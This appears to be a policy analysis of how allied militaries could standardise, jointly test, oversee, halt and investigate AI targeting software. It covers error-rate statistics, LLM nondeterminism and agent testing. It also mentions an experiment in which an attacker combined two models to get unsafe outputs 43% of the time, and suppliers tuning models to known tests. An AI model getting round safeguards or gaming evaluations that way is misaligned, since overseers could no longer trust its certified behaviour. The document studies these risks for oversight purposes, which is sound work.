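ECFR supports common standards but warns that they could lock Europe into American software, because whoever defines a standard influences how allies operate and upgrade their forces. Its main example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones from different manufacturers. The software is nominally open source, but ECFR writes that the US Air Force manages its integration, updates and distribution, and that European manufacturers say they have not seen the source code for substantial parts of it. The claim about the source code rests on interviews with developers at two companies, which have their own products to protect, but a government could check it by asking for the code.

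American export rules also cover parts of the architecture, and they could limit what Europeans do with drones they built themselves. ECFR cites the Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles that Britain and France gave Ukraine. At first, Ukraine could not use them against targets inside Russia, because the planning software and data fell under American rules and Washington had to approve.

ECFR proposes that every participating government be able to read the source code, and that an independent multinational authority certify, manage and distribute the software. It compares this body to the Linux Foundation, which looks after the core of an operating system that many companies use but no single company controls. If the United States refuses, ECFR wants the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine to build their own architecture despite the high cost.

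A separate system would also carry military risks. GLOBSEC US Foundation sees the greatest danger in "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO pursues interoperability and the EU pursues technological independence until their systems no longer work together in a crisis. It shares ECFR's concern about reliance on American cloud services and software, but proposes a common baseline for responsible AI that NATO and the EU could both use while keeping their separate roles.

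### The same rules with different models

Wei and Shu argue that allies can use different models if they have compatible ways to record where data came from, which restrictions apply to it, what the software did and which person authorised the result. Allies may therefore not have to choose between one American system and two incompatible ones. Each state would keep its own layer of software around the model to apply national rules, and could replace the model without rebuilding everything else. Their test for a buyer is whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

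In the warehouse example, Ally A could use an American model and Ally B a French one. A would send its nomination in a common format that lists the model's version, score and tested error rate in similar terrain, and the officer who accepted the nomination. B's software could then apply B's own rule, such as requiring a second source for a building in a town. Lynch's proposal of a common model and interface would also let B read A's nomination, but the two countries would lose the second opinion that a different model provides.

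That benefit can be large. In the earlier example, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raised 90 correct alerts and 245 false ones. Suppose a second model has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, and the allies act only on alerts that both models raise. They would get 81 correct alerts and about 12 false ones, so the share of correct alerts would rise from 27% to about 87%, but they would miss nine more launchers. Real models would do less well, because the same decoy or blurred image can fool both.

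The proposal is still only a design. Wei and Shu present no experiment, and they withhold the inner workings of their own system as proprietary, even though their paper is about the dangers of suppliers' secrets. A small country might also struggle to find engineers to maintain its own layer, and a common format would not make the French model's scores comparable with the American model's.

Somebody would also have to maintain the format, so ECFR's question about who controls the standard would remain. If one country's air force released every update on its own schedule, an ally with a different model might no longer be able to load its nominations on the shared screen.

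## How could allies test military AI together?

An ally that receives a target nomination with a tested error rate still has to decide whether to trust the test. It could repeat the test, which few small countries can afford, or accept its partner's result. In a joint test, several countries would share the work and check one another's methods. NATO has not announced such a test for targeting software, but researchers have proposed most of its parts, and allied forces already use some of them to qualify people and equipment.

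### A joint test from start to finish

Suppose five allies want to use a detector that finds missile launchers in drone footage and nominates them for a shared strike list. They first have to agree on how they will use it, in enough detail for testers to reproduce the conditions. They might specify daylight footage from a certain height and an officer who has five minutes to check each nomination. They also have to agree on which mistake to count. Here it is probably putting a civilian vehicle on the strike list, while troops at a base within range of the launchers would worry more about launchers the software misses. The allies don't have to agree on how many mistakes are acceptable, because if they all count the same mistake in the same way, each government can apply its own limit to the result.

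Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that testing without a stated claim produces data that meet a procedural requirement but don't help anyone judge the system. They suggest borrowing a method from developers of self-driving cars, who state the weather, roads and speeds a car can handle and then test that claim. They acknowledge that war is harder to describe this way, partly because an enemy will try to create conditions that aren't on the list.

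The testers then freeze the version, including the model, the confidence threshold and the software around them, and every ally receives an identical copy.

Next, each ally builds a test set from its own footage, so one contributes scenes of snow, another of desert and a third of a crowded port. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, sees political value in this variety. If a system performs predictably in an unfamiliar test environment, allies have evidence that it doesn't just suit American tests.

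The allies keep their test sets secret from the supplier, because developers who know the test can tune a model to it without improving its performance in the field. Each ally can also keep its footage at home by running the frozen copy on its own computers and sending its partners only the counts, which avoids much of the paperwork that slows intelligence sharing. But a country could then use an easy test set, either to make a national product look good or because its analysts labelled the images badly. The allies would need shared labelling rules, such as whether an inflatable decoy counts as a launcher, and visiting inspectors who can look at the footage without copying it.

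Officers will catch some of the software's mistakes and miss others, so they have to be part of the test. Testers could give officers from several countries a mixture of right and wrong nominations, under the time limit of the planned operation, and count how many of each they approve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends testing human-AI teams as well as models. It cites an American programme on AI air combat in which expert test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this distrust, or the excessive trust that Patriot crews placed in their system in 2003.

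The testers report the results separately for each condition, and the allies issue a certificate for the uses that the evidence supports. A certificate might cover using the detector over desert in daylight, by officers who have completed a certain course, and exclude using it over snow. The certificate needs an expiry date, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, there is no consensus on how often to retest a system in service, so any date is partly a guess. Richard and colleagues want defined conditions under which the evidence stops being valid, and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. A new model, region or kind of enemy camouflage could each end a certificate early.

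When the supplier changes the software, a computer can run the new version on the stored footage overnight. Analysts then review the cases where the old and new versions produce different results and decide whether to repeat the slower tests with officers. The supplier learns something from every score it sees, so each rerun makes the test set a little less useful, and the allies have to keep adding fresh footage.

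### How many trials are enough?

The earlier calculation for a detector with 30 clean test cases works for any number *n* of independent trials without a failure. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence. This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

An ally that runs 60 trials with no failures can claim only that the failure rate is below about 5%. To show a rate below 1%, it would need 299 trials without a failure. If five allies each run 60 comparable trials without a failure, their 300 combined trials are enough to support the 1% claim. At five minutes a trial, a test with officers would take five hours in each country instead of 25 hours in one.

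The allies can combine their trial results only if they all tested the same version of the software for the same use. The trials must also be independent. If 300 frames show only 60 vehicles, five frames each, they may provide little more information than 60 trials, because the software will tend to get all five frames of a vehicle right or all five wrong.

Even a valid total can hide a weak spot, as in this invented result:

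| Condition | Trials | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 120 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Forest | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Snow | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Decoys nearby | 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| All conditions | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The 1% claim holds for this mix of conditions, but an ally that will fight in snow can claim only that the failure rate there is below about 5%. If the true rate were 4% in snow and 0.1% everywhere else, the average for the mix would be just under 0.9%, and there would be a 7% chance that all 300 trials had no failures.

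A rate of 1% may also be too high. In a region with 5,000 civilian vehicles, it would put 50 of them on the list. To show that the number is no more than five, the allies would need about 3,000 trials without an error. That is realistic for software running on stored footage but not for officers.

If one trial fails, the allies would need 473 trials in total to claim a failure rate below 1%. Counting clean trials therefore suits rare and grave failures, such as nominating a marked hospital as a target. For common errors, pooling results gives a more precise estimate. If 10% of a detector's nominations are wrong, a sample of 60 gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, while a sample of 300 gives about 3.

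If the supplier releases a new model every 30 days and the allies adopt each one promptly, as the Pentagon's 30-day target encourages, the trial count goes back to zero every month. An ally that runs 60 trials a month would have 300 after five months, but only 60 on each model. Five allies could together complete 300 trials on one model within the month, but if they needed 20 days, their certificate would apply for only ten days before the next model arrived. Statisticians can give results from an older version some weight, but they need evidence that the two versions behave alike. The allies would probably do better to certify one release in six and keep it for half a year.

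### Why matching software is not enough

Two allies with identical copies of a model may still get different results from it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the large language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They had set the model to always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in theory every answer should have been the same. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

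The cause was that servers group different users' requests into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round their results, the order can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and this affects the rest of the answer.

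The researchers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. This made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, another program for running language models.

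The experiment did not compare different kinds of hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, found that a model's answers can change significantly with the number or version of the graphics processors, and with the batch size. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, because a small rounding difference early on can change the later steps. The Thinking Machines fix wouldn't necessarily remove the differences between processors, since a calculation that repeats exactly on one may still give a different result on another.

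Most of these differences are harmless, and the 80 versions of the biography aren't necessarily errors. But small differences could matter near a threshold. If a vehicle scores 0.7001 on one ally's computer and 0.6999 on another's, and the software displays only vehicles that score at least 0.70, only the first ally will see it. The experiment used text about a physicist, so it can't show how often this would happen in targeting software.

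Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a more serious way identical software can behave differently. In its example, two allied drones must each receive a verification result before they recommend passing a sensor track to another system. One drone's computer is under heavier load, misses the deadline and switches to its fallback procedure. A well-designed fallback waits or asks a person, but a badly designed one might treat the unverified track as verified. Overheating can have the same effect because it slows processors.

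The article proposes that each ally replay the same missions on the hardware it actually uses. Testers would vary the workload, power, heat and response times, first one at a time to find causes, then together. They would verify that the software never gains a permission because a check timed out, and count missed checks, forbidden actions and needless delays, but they would not require identical wording. Each ally could keep its own hardware and rules, and none would have to share classified mission data.

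The article presents this as a future risk and cites no military case. The test is still worth doing, because engineers can easily reproduce a missed deadline and fix the fallback before anyone depends on it. But machines that agree in a replay could all be wrong, so testers still need to know what was really in the footage. Eurasia Review describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on one million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The result suggests that two allies with different models will catch fewer of each other's mistakes than they might hope.

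### Testing AI agents

AI agents are harder to test than detectors because they choose their own sources and tools at each step. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme whose agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods can support such promises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the established methods and concluded that all eight hold less well for agents.

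One assumption is that a tester can try one case to represent a group of similar cases. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes to move two units. Moving a maintenance unit between support areas does little harm, but moving the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force attacks leaves it exposed. A tester who classed both moves as "unit reassignments" might try only the less harmful one.

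Established tests also assume that a system stays the same until somebody changes it. An agent that remembers earlier shifts can change its behaviour without any new software, so a certificate tied to a version number would stay valid even after the behaviour changed. Memory also complicates the pooled count. Wiping it before every run makes the trials independent but tests an agent that no headquarters will use, while leaving it in place lets each run affect the next. The allies could instead start their runs from several saved memories and report each as a separate condition.

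In one of the paper's scenarios, each ally's agent reports in ordinary language to a coalition agent, which merges the reports for commanders. When another country's agent joins, it changes a system that the other allies have already certified. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker combined those models on purpose, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents in a headquarters would fail. But because models can be less safe together than alone, the allies would have to test the combination again whenever an agent joins, even if every agent has its own certificate.

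Richard and colleagues think testers could still support ten narrower claims about agents if the methods mature. Testers might show, for instance, that an agent stays within a stated role, that software checks its most consequential actions against written rules before it can take them, and that its results vary from run to run only within a known range. Some of the evidence would have to be gathered while the agent is in use. A headquarters could keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified, give it a sample of the live agent's tasks, and check how far the live agent's results have drifted from the copy's.

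The paper reviews methods, and its authors ran no tests. They saw only public documents, found their interviewees through personal contacts, and acknowledge that secret programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Many of the methods they recommend are unproven in military command. The paper is therefore a good list of what a joint test of agents should examine, but weak evidence that any particular agent is unsafe. They also left for later what they consider the largest gap, how to show that a person can really supervise such a system.

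### How allies already qualify people and equipment

The closest precedent is a memorandum of agreement between the United States and its NATO partners on how to train and evaluate joint terminal attack controllers (JTACs), the people who direct aircraft onto targets. The targets are often close to friendly troops, so pilots may have to trust a foreign controller they have never met.

The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2023) applies the memorandum to American airmen. A controller must score at least 80% on a 50-question closed-book exam, then direct a mission with live aircraft or in an accredited simulator. No controller may take two consecutive mission evaluations in a simulator. Units keep enough questions for at least four exams without repeats, for much the same reason that AI testers need fresh footage. Controllers must pass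 again within 18 months.

The scheme also accredits national programmes, so partners don't have to check each controller themselves. According to DVIDS's *146th Air Support Operations Squadron and Estonian JTACs strengthen partner nation capabilities*, Estonia needed access to an accredited school, a manual setting out who is responsible for certification, a formal request through a steering committee and a signature on the memorandum. Preparation took a year. U.S. European Command's *Latvian Joint Terminal Attack Controller course builds partnership, reinforces capability* describes a refresher course, required by the memorandum, for controllers from nine countries. De La Fé's *USAFE-AFAFRICA Warfare Center sharpens the NATO joint warfighter* reports that an American training centre has also talked with eight NATO partners about courses for instructors and evaluators. NATO Allied Command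 Transformation has built a digital system to track and share qualifications, which allies used to record in paper logbooks and spreadsheets.

Allies could copy much of this for AI, including the common standard, the accredited evaluators and the expiry date. They should not copy the exemption for deployments. The American manual waives the 18-month limit while a controller is deployed and allows no evaluations in combat zones. This makes sense for an experienced person, who can be tested after coming home. Software should be tested during deployment, because that is when the terrain, the enemy and perhaps the model itself change. An 18-month limit may also be too long for software, since a supplier that released a new model every month would release 18 in that time.

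Test and evaluation agreements let allies share facilities. In 2021 Stanley-Lockman listed 11 agreements between the United States and individual allies, as well as a five-nation programme with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They let one country pay to use another's test sites when it needs them, so the partners don't have to fund a joint centre first. She suggests offering AI tests as a paid service in the same way, which would help a small ally with no test range of its own. The agreements also let the United States post staff to foreign facilities, which would suit visiting inspectors. But access to a test site doesn't by itself oblige anyone to share the results or accept them.

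NATO's interoperability trials already bring together the equipment and engineers that a joint AI test would need. Eurasia Review reports that in October 2026 the alliance described counter-drone experiments that connected sensors, command systems and weapons from different countries and manufacturers. Organisers could feed in footage whose contents are already known, then check whether the resulting target reports are accurate as well as whether the systems connect.

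Airworthiness shows how mutual recognition can work. A military aviation authority can check that a foreign authority has competent staff and sound procedures before accepting its certificate that an aircraft is safe to fly. It can then accept some of the foreign authority's findings and check only what differs, such as equipment added for its own air force. European military authorities have a common set of questions for examining one another. The method transfers imperfectly to AI, partly because aircraft designs change more slowly than AI systems. Countries also agree on what counts as a crash, but they may disagree about how many false nominations are acceptable on a strike list. Allies could therefore recognise a measured error rate but would still have to decide for themselves whether it is low enough.

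### Three ways to organise the tests

Allies could set up one common test centre, agree to accept one another's results, or agree on methods and each run their own tests.

| | Common test centre | Mutual recognition | Shared methods, national tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | One multinational staff | One ally on behalf of the others | Each ally, under the same rules |
| Where the test data stays | At the centre | With the ally that tests | In each country |
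| Trials behind a claim | As many as the centre can run | Only those of the ally that tests | Those of all the allies together |
| Speed with a new version | Depends on the queue | Fast | Depends on the slowest ally |
| Main weakness | Allies may withhold their best data | One ally's blind spots pass to the rest | Tests may differ in practice |

A common centre would produce the most consistent results, and small allies could use expertise they can't afford alone. But the centre would need classified footage that governments find hard to release, and Stanley-Lockman warns that plans to pool resources quickly run into problems with political coordination and budgets.

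Mutual recognition saves the most work, but it adds no evidence. If four allies accept a partner's 60 trials without a failure, all five countries are relying on the same 60 trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below 5%. The four allies may also adopt the partner's view of which mistakes to count.

For software that nominates targets, shared methods with national tests seem best. They give the allies 300 trials instead of 60 and let each ally keep its own footage. Mutual recognition would be enough for features that don't depend on the terrain or the user, such as recording the software's version or obeying a "not for targeting" tag. An ally without testers could pay a neighbour to run the tests on its footage. NATO's review board or a smaller group of willing allies could keep the methods up to date.

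### Would joint tests cause delay or reveal weaknesses?

Five countries take longer to agree than one, and the first joint test could take months to prepare because the allies have to settle the use, the mistakes to count and the labelling rules. They would do this only once for each use, not for every version, and could then test at the same time. To keep one slow ally from delaying the rest, they could set a deadline and base the certificate on the results received by then. If only three of the five allies finish, their 180 trials without a mistake would support a claim that the mistake rate is below about 1.7%, rather than 1%. In an emergency, a commander could still use an uncertified version for a less dangerous task, such as sending a drone to take a closer look.

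The worry about secrecy is harder to answer, because what a detector misses is more likely to leak from 32 governments than from one. The allies could share only failure counts with most members and restrict images of the failed cases to countries that will use the system. Even so, a certificate that covers desert and forest but not snow would hint that the detector might have trouble in snow. But an enemy can discover some weaknesses anyway by putting out decoys and watching what happens, and if the allies haven't tested for those weaknesses, the enemy may learn of them first.

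Some governments may refuse for less respectable reasons. A country's product could lose export orders if it does badly in a partner's test, and a government that knows a system's error rate has less of an excuse after a wrongful strike. Suppliers may also object to giving frozen copies of their systems to laboratories in five countries. Allies that buy together could make access for testers a condition of the contract, which a small country would struggle to do alone.

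The allies could start with a detector they are about to retire. The results would be of little use to an enemy, and the allies would find out whether five countries can label the same footage the same way.

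## What safeguards would work during and after a joint operation?

A certificate from a joint test covers only the conditions tested, and an operation will soon produce others. Allies therefore need rules agreed beforehand, checks while officers are deciding, and a way to correct a fault in every force that uses the software. Each of these has drawbacks, and most can fail while the paperwork looks in order.

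### Declaring who may do what

Oktenli proposes that before allies field a shared autonomous system, each state should declare its authority threshold in machine-readable form. One state might enter "a person approves every engagement" and another "automatic engagement inside an approved area". The system would apply the strictest threshold declared by any participating state and log which one it used at the moment of action. In exercises, allies would also rehearse cases where their thresholds differ.

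The public declarations that Oktenli proposes in Global Security Review would also state how to recall a pending action. A vague entry such as "appropriate human judgement" would give the software nothing to apply. The article on The Cove suggests a more exact format, a matrix of five phases of targeting, three tempos (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for AI (supporting a decision, recommending an action, and recommending and executing it). The article leaves the 45 cells for the Australian defence department to fill in. If every ally filled in the same matrix, planners could see before deployment where two countries differ. The main drawback would be the time it takes lawyers and planners.

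The strictest-rule default could give the most cautious ally a veto over everyone else's weapons. In the earlier attack by ten drones, the defenders had 45 seconds to decide. Suppose an officer needs nine seconds to approve a shot and every shot hits. If the whole base has to follow the one ally that requires approval for each shot, a single officer can approve five shots, and five drones get through. A second officer could approve the other five, so the problem is partly a shortage of officers. But against 50 drones the base would need ten officers.

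It can also be hard to say which rule is strictest. Suppose one ally requires human approval but accepts a confidence score of 0.70, while another allows automatic fire but only above 0.90. Software that applied the stricter value of each setting would require both human approval and a score above 0.90, a rule that neither government chose. Holding fire also isn't always the cautious choice, because people on the base may die if the guns don't fire.

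Allies could instead let a state opt out of an action while the others proceed, much as national vetoes already work. In the drone attack, the cautious ally's officer would approve five shots for its own guns, while the other allies' guns fired on the other five drones automatically. This works less well when a state contributes something other than a weapon. If its radar found the target, it has taken part even if its guns did not fire. To opt out, it would have to withhold its data too, and doing so late could leave its partners without information they were relying on.

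An enemy could exploit either arrangement. If all the allies use one threshold, the enemy needs to discover only one limit, and a drone circling just outside the approved area is safe from every gun. If allies can opt out, the enemy can attack the cautious ally's sector. Allies could cover each sector with guns from several countries and keep the exact distances and scores secret, though an enemy could still probe for them.

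The strictest rule makes most sense for a weapon that several states own or operate together, because no state can opt out without stopping it. For everything else, an opt-out fits better with how coalitions already fight. In both cases, allies should log which rule the system applied, because this takes little effort and would settle any dispute on that point after a wrongful strike.

Oktenli would also add an annex on autonomy to the United States' consultations with allies it has promised to defend, such as the consultations it formalised with Japan in December 2024. The annex would settle in advance how governments tell one another about an engagement by an autonomous weapon, review it and, where necessary, de-escalate. For example, they could quickly tell the adversary that nobody had ordered a wider attack.

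### Which judgements should stay human?

A threshold determines when a person must decide, but not what they should consider. In War on the Rocks, Summers urged allies to agree now which judgements to reserve for humans. Summers draws on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether it should.

Summers gives the example of an enemy commander in a compound, whom a coalition could lawfully kill. The compound is close to a site of great cultural importance. The commander is in secret talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and a strike would almost certainly end them. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he will go. Summers argues that no algorithm can resolve this, and that a person has to weigh the values and answer for the result.

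An allied agreement could list such cases by subject, for example strikes that might end negotiations, damage a cultural site or draw in another country. It would have to name who decides, because allies often disagree more about whether to strike than about whether a strike would be lawful. Summers expects the list to change as AI improves, but more for some kinds of judgement than for others.

Summers also wants to use AI to improve oversight. A second system could act as a "live red team", constantly testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could give people more time for the hard cases. If one official had to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours and the red team flagged 50 of them, spending 30 seconds on each of the others would leave about 19 minutes for each flagged case.

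But those 19 minutes come from the other 950 targets, each of which would get little more than the disputed 20 seconds in the reports about Lavender. If the red team shared the first model's blind spots, the dangerous targets would be among the 950. Summers recognises the risk that software may determine which options a commander sees, and treats it as a problem for designers to solve. Testers could measure the risk by planting known mistakes among the recommendations and counting how many the red team flags.

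### Labels, second approvals and the lawyer's questions

The Cove article offers five draft procedures that a unit could try before its next exercise. The author presents them as examples to provoke discussion and does not report any trials of them.

Under one safeguard, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag showing where the data came from. The commander repeats each item before authorising a strike or, when time is short, signs a checklist of the same four items. The procedure takes a few seconds and makes a change of model harder to overlook. It could also become a ritual, since a commander can repeat "0.94" without knowing how often such a score is right in that terrain. The information would be more useful if it included the share of alerts that proved correct in testing and the computer setup, because Eurasia Review warns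 that the same model can behave differently on two allies' machines.

The second procedure is a warning flag for recommendations that use data of unknown origin or that come from a partner or a recently updated model. The flag doesn't stop a strike, but it changes what staff must record and when they must review the strike afterwards. In a coalition, most recommendations might come from a partner, and officers soon ignore a warning that is always on. A unit could limit the partner criterion to partners that have not supplied test results.

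The third safeguard requires a second person to approve some strikes, such as those with a high estimate of civilian harm or those that a partner's system recommended. In the earlier example of a headquarters with 200 nominations, officers approved four of the 20 wrong ones. A second officer who worked independently and also caught four out of five errors would leave about one. If the second officer looked at the same screen and caught only one of the four, three would remain. The second officer should therefore see the original footage before the software's marked-up version.

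A second check of all 184 nominations that passed the first would take about nine hours at three minutes each. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, warns that human approval can become a formality once there are more targets than any operator can review. A unit therefore has to reserve the second check for the cases that need it most. The Cove proposes that each unit set the maximum delay, and the unit should also decide what happens when time runs out. If there is no answer by then, a planned attack should not go ahead.

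The fourth procedure is a script for the legal officer, with five questions:

1. Can staff identify the target as lawful from evidence that doesn't depend on the AI?
2. Is the strike still proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm?
3. Where did the data behind the recommendation come from, and which warning flags apply?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects?
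5. "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?"

In the author's scene, the legal officer had 30 seconds, or six for each question. Lawyers could settle much of the third and fourth questions before the shift begins, which leaves more time for the first two. The first is the most valuable because it can stop a strike that rests only on a model's output, but it fails if the "independent" evidence has passed through the same model. The author reminds commanders, "You can say no," but doesn't specify what should happen after a bad answer.

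The fifth safeguard is an automatic review after every strike that AI recommended. The unit records the model, its confidence score, the checks staff made and any flag on the training data. A higher headquarters combines the records from several units and uses them to revise doctrine.

### Stopping a partner's system

Officers who notice a fault during an operation need to be able to stop the system. Oktenli proposes in Global Security Review that allies adopt a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system "regardless of which flag it flies". Halting a gun might mean returning it to manual control, while halting an armed drone might mean flying it to a safe area. Halting decision support software would mean removing the faulty version's nominations from every shared list and going back to the previous version or to manual work.

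The procedure has to specify who may order a halt and who may lift it. It would be reasonable to let any participating state stop a system that nominates targets for planned strikes, and to require both its owner and the coalition commander to agree before it restarts. A mistaken halt of such a system usually only delays a strike. An air defence gun needs a tighter rule, because a halt during an attack could be as deadly as a malfunction.

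An enemy will also try to send a fake halt order or jam the real one, so the allies need to authenticate the message and decide what each system does when it loses contact. The misunderstood "ready" order in Hawley's account of the lost US Navy jet suggests that rehearsal matters as much as engineering. Crews from different countries should practise the exact words, in the language they will use, on one another's equipment.

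### Logs that a partner can read

Investigators can correct a mistake only if they can find out how it happened. Summers points to the American review of a mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. If no one can trace how an AI system came to nominate a target, the force cannot learn from its failures this way.

A useful log would include the images, the model version, the score, both thresholds and what the screen displayed. It would also record who approved the strike and how long each person took. Nobody can yet reliably read a large model's reasons from its internal calculations, but investigators with a frozen copy of the model can replay the same images and change one thing at a time.

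Partners need access to the log, but not to all of it at once. The owner could share the version, scores and times immediately, and release the images to investigators after a serious incident. Each ally could also hold a digital fingerprint of every entry, a short code that would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents. Logging takes storage and creates another secret to protect. Records can also be lost through ordinary failures, as the Hawija footage was, so at least two states should hold copies.

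### How NATO investigates air accidents

NATO's STANAG 3531 agreement already sets out a procedure for investigating accidents that involve several countries. *Safety Investigation and Reporting of Accidents/Incidents Involving Military Aircraft and/or Missiles* (1991) is an older edition of the agreement. NATO restricts access to the current edition, dated May 2021, but national documents show how the procedure works.

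The Department of the Army's *Investigation of NATO Nation Aircraft or Missile Accidents and Incidents* (1980) put an early form of joint investigation into American practice. The country where an accident happened guarded the wreckage and notified the others. Each country involved then appointed investigators to a combined committee, under a coordinating group made up of the senior member from each country. The country that operated the aircraft supplied the president. Nobody with a direct link to the causes or a personal interest in the outcome could take part. If the investigators disagreed about the causes, the report stated each national view.

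Two of these rules would suit AI well. One was that a country whose equipment or personnel had contributed to an accident was notified and invited to join the investigation. For AI, this would bring in the owner of a model as well as the state that dropped the bomb. The other let countries record separate national views in one report, which would improve on the way the two countries each published their own account of the Tornado's loss.

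The committee's sole purpose was to prevent another accident. Other inquiries handled discipline and compensation. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) explains how the United States keeps safety and legal investigations apart today. Different people run them, and legal investigators may not attend the safety board's meetings or see its confidential material. A commander may not use the safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation. If safety investigators find evidence that a crime caused the event, they must stop, and the legal investigators receive the names of all witnesses and the material that isn't confidential.

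This separation matters because people who fear punishment may not admit their mistakes. An analyst who approved a target after a five-second look is more likely to say so if doing so can't end their career. But confidentiality could also protect a government from embarrassment after civilian deaths. After a wrongful strike, the allies should therefore treat the logs as ordinary evidence, open to both inquiries, and keep only witness statements and the safety board's analysis confidential.

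*Multinational Military Mishap Investigation* (Sauer, 2017) describes how the procedure worked after a US Marine Corps F/A-18 crashed on private land in Britain. Britain had overall responsibility because the crash happened there, but the Marines, who had operated the aircraft, conducted the investigation. A British officer acted as liaison with the civilian authorities, and the RAF supplied air traffic control tapes and data from three radar stations. In a separate legal investigation, American investigators had access to the physical evidence, could question witnesses themselves, and produced a report for public release.

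The US Naval Safety Command's *Safety Investigations with Foreign Partners* describes two investigations that went badly. After an American MV-22B aircraft crashed in Norway in March 2022, the Norwegian investigators regarded STANAG 3531 as more of a suggestion than a mandate. At first they kept the American board away from the site and the flight recorder, and they accidentally recorded over part of the crew's camera footage. After another MV-22B crashed in Australia in August 2023, a local coroner who didn't know about the agreement on visiting forces took control of the site under Australian law. Resolving the dispute took several days and the federal government's intervention. Some officials also appeared not to know about a matching agreement between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

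The Naval Safety Command therefore wants commanders to write an investigation plan before any exercise, with advice from the host country and the embassy. For AI, the plan should name the people who will secure the logs and the frozen copy in the first hour, since someone could overwrite them as easily as the Norwegians overwrote the camera footage.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because STANAG 3531 gives each country the right to its own investigation and American guidance forbids sharing confidential safety information with foreign governments without very strict agreements. The Department of the Air Force runs its own investigation separately from the NATO one and generally keeps foreign exchange officers off its boards. However, the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) has a section on sharing such information with foreign military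 safety agencies, and it provides for safety, legal and criminal inquiries into friendly fire. Allies would have to negotiate access to AI findings before an incident gives any government something to hide.

### Sharing incidents

An investigation of one strike may miss a pattern that several countries' reports would reveal. Suppose five allies each handle 1,000 target nominations a month, and a fault affects one in 1,000. Each ally would see about one case a month and might dismiss it as bad luck, but a shared register would show about five. The register should include mistakes officers caught in time, because they are more common than wrongful strikes and easier for governments to admit.

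Allied air forces have done something similar for years. NATO's *Exchange of Flight Safety Information* (2016) set procedures for members to share safety information, through national contacts, about the aircraft types, drones and missiles they use. NATO's *Aeromedical Aspects of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2018) gives a minimum list of data to record so that countries can compare accidents. The list starts with the aircraft's type, serial number and flying time since its last major service. An AI incident report could start with the model, the version and the date of the last update. The standard also records where members can't or won't comply. The Czech Republic, for instance, lacked the equipment for some tests on damaged helmets.

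CSET recommends that military units appoint a Responsible AI officer to document software flaws and user mistakes, much as units already report other accidents. This officer could file the national reports, but somebody also has to be responsible for the register and act on what it contains. NATO's auditors found that no strategic-level committee received reports on workplace health and safety across the alliance. If nobody is responsible for the AI register, its reports could easily go unread.

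### From a wrong nomination to a corrected setting

In this invented case, Allies A, B, C and D use the same detector, which A owns. On Monday A installs an update. On Thursday the detector gives a parked lorry carrying steel pipes a score of 0.83, just above the threshold of 0.80, and marks it as a missile launcher.

B's operator reads out the label, including the warnings "from a partner" and "recently updated". The second approver looks at the same marked-up image and agrees. The lawyer asks for evidence that doesn't depend on the AI, and an analyst mentions footage from another drone. Nobody realises that the same model processed that footage. B strikes the lorry and kills two farm workers.

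After the strike, B's staff see the pipes in the footage and order a halt. The new version's 14 pending nominations disappear from all four allies' lists, and the allies return to the old version. A and B each secure a copy of the logs. B opens a legal investigation, and the four allies form a separate safety committee.

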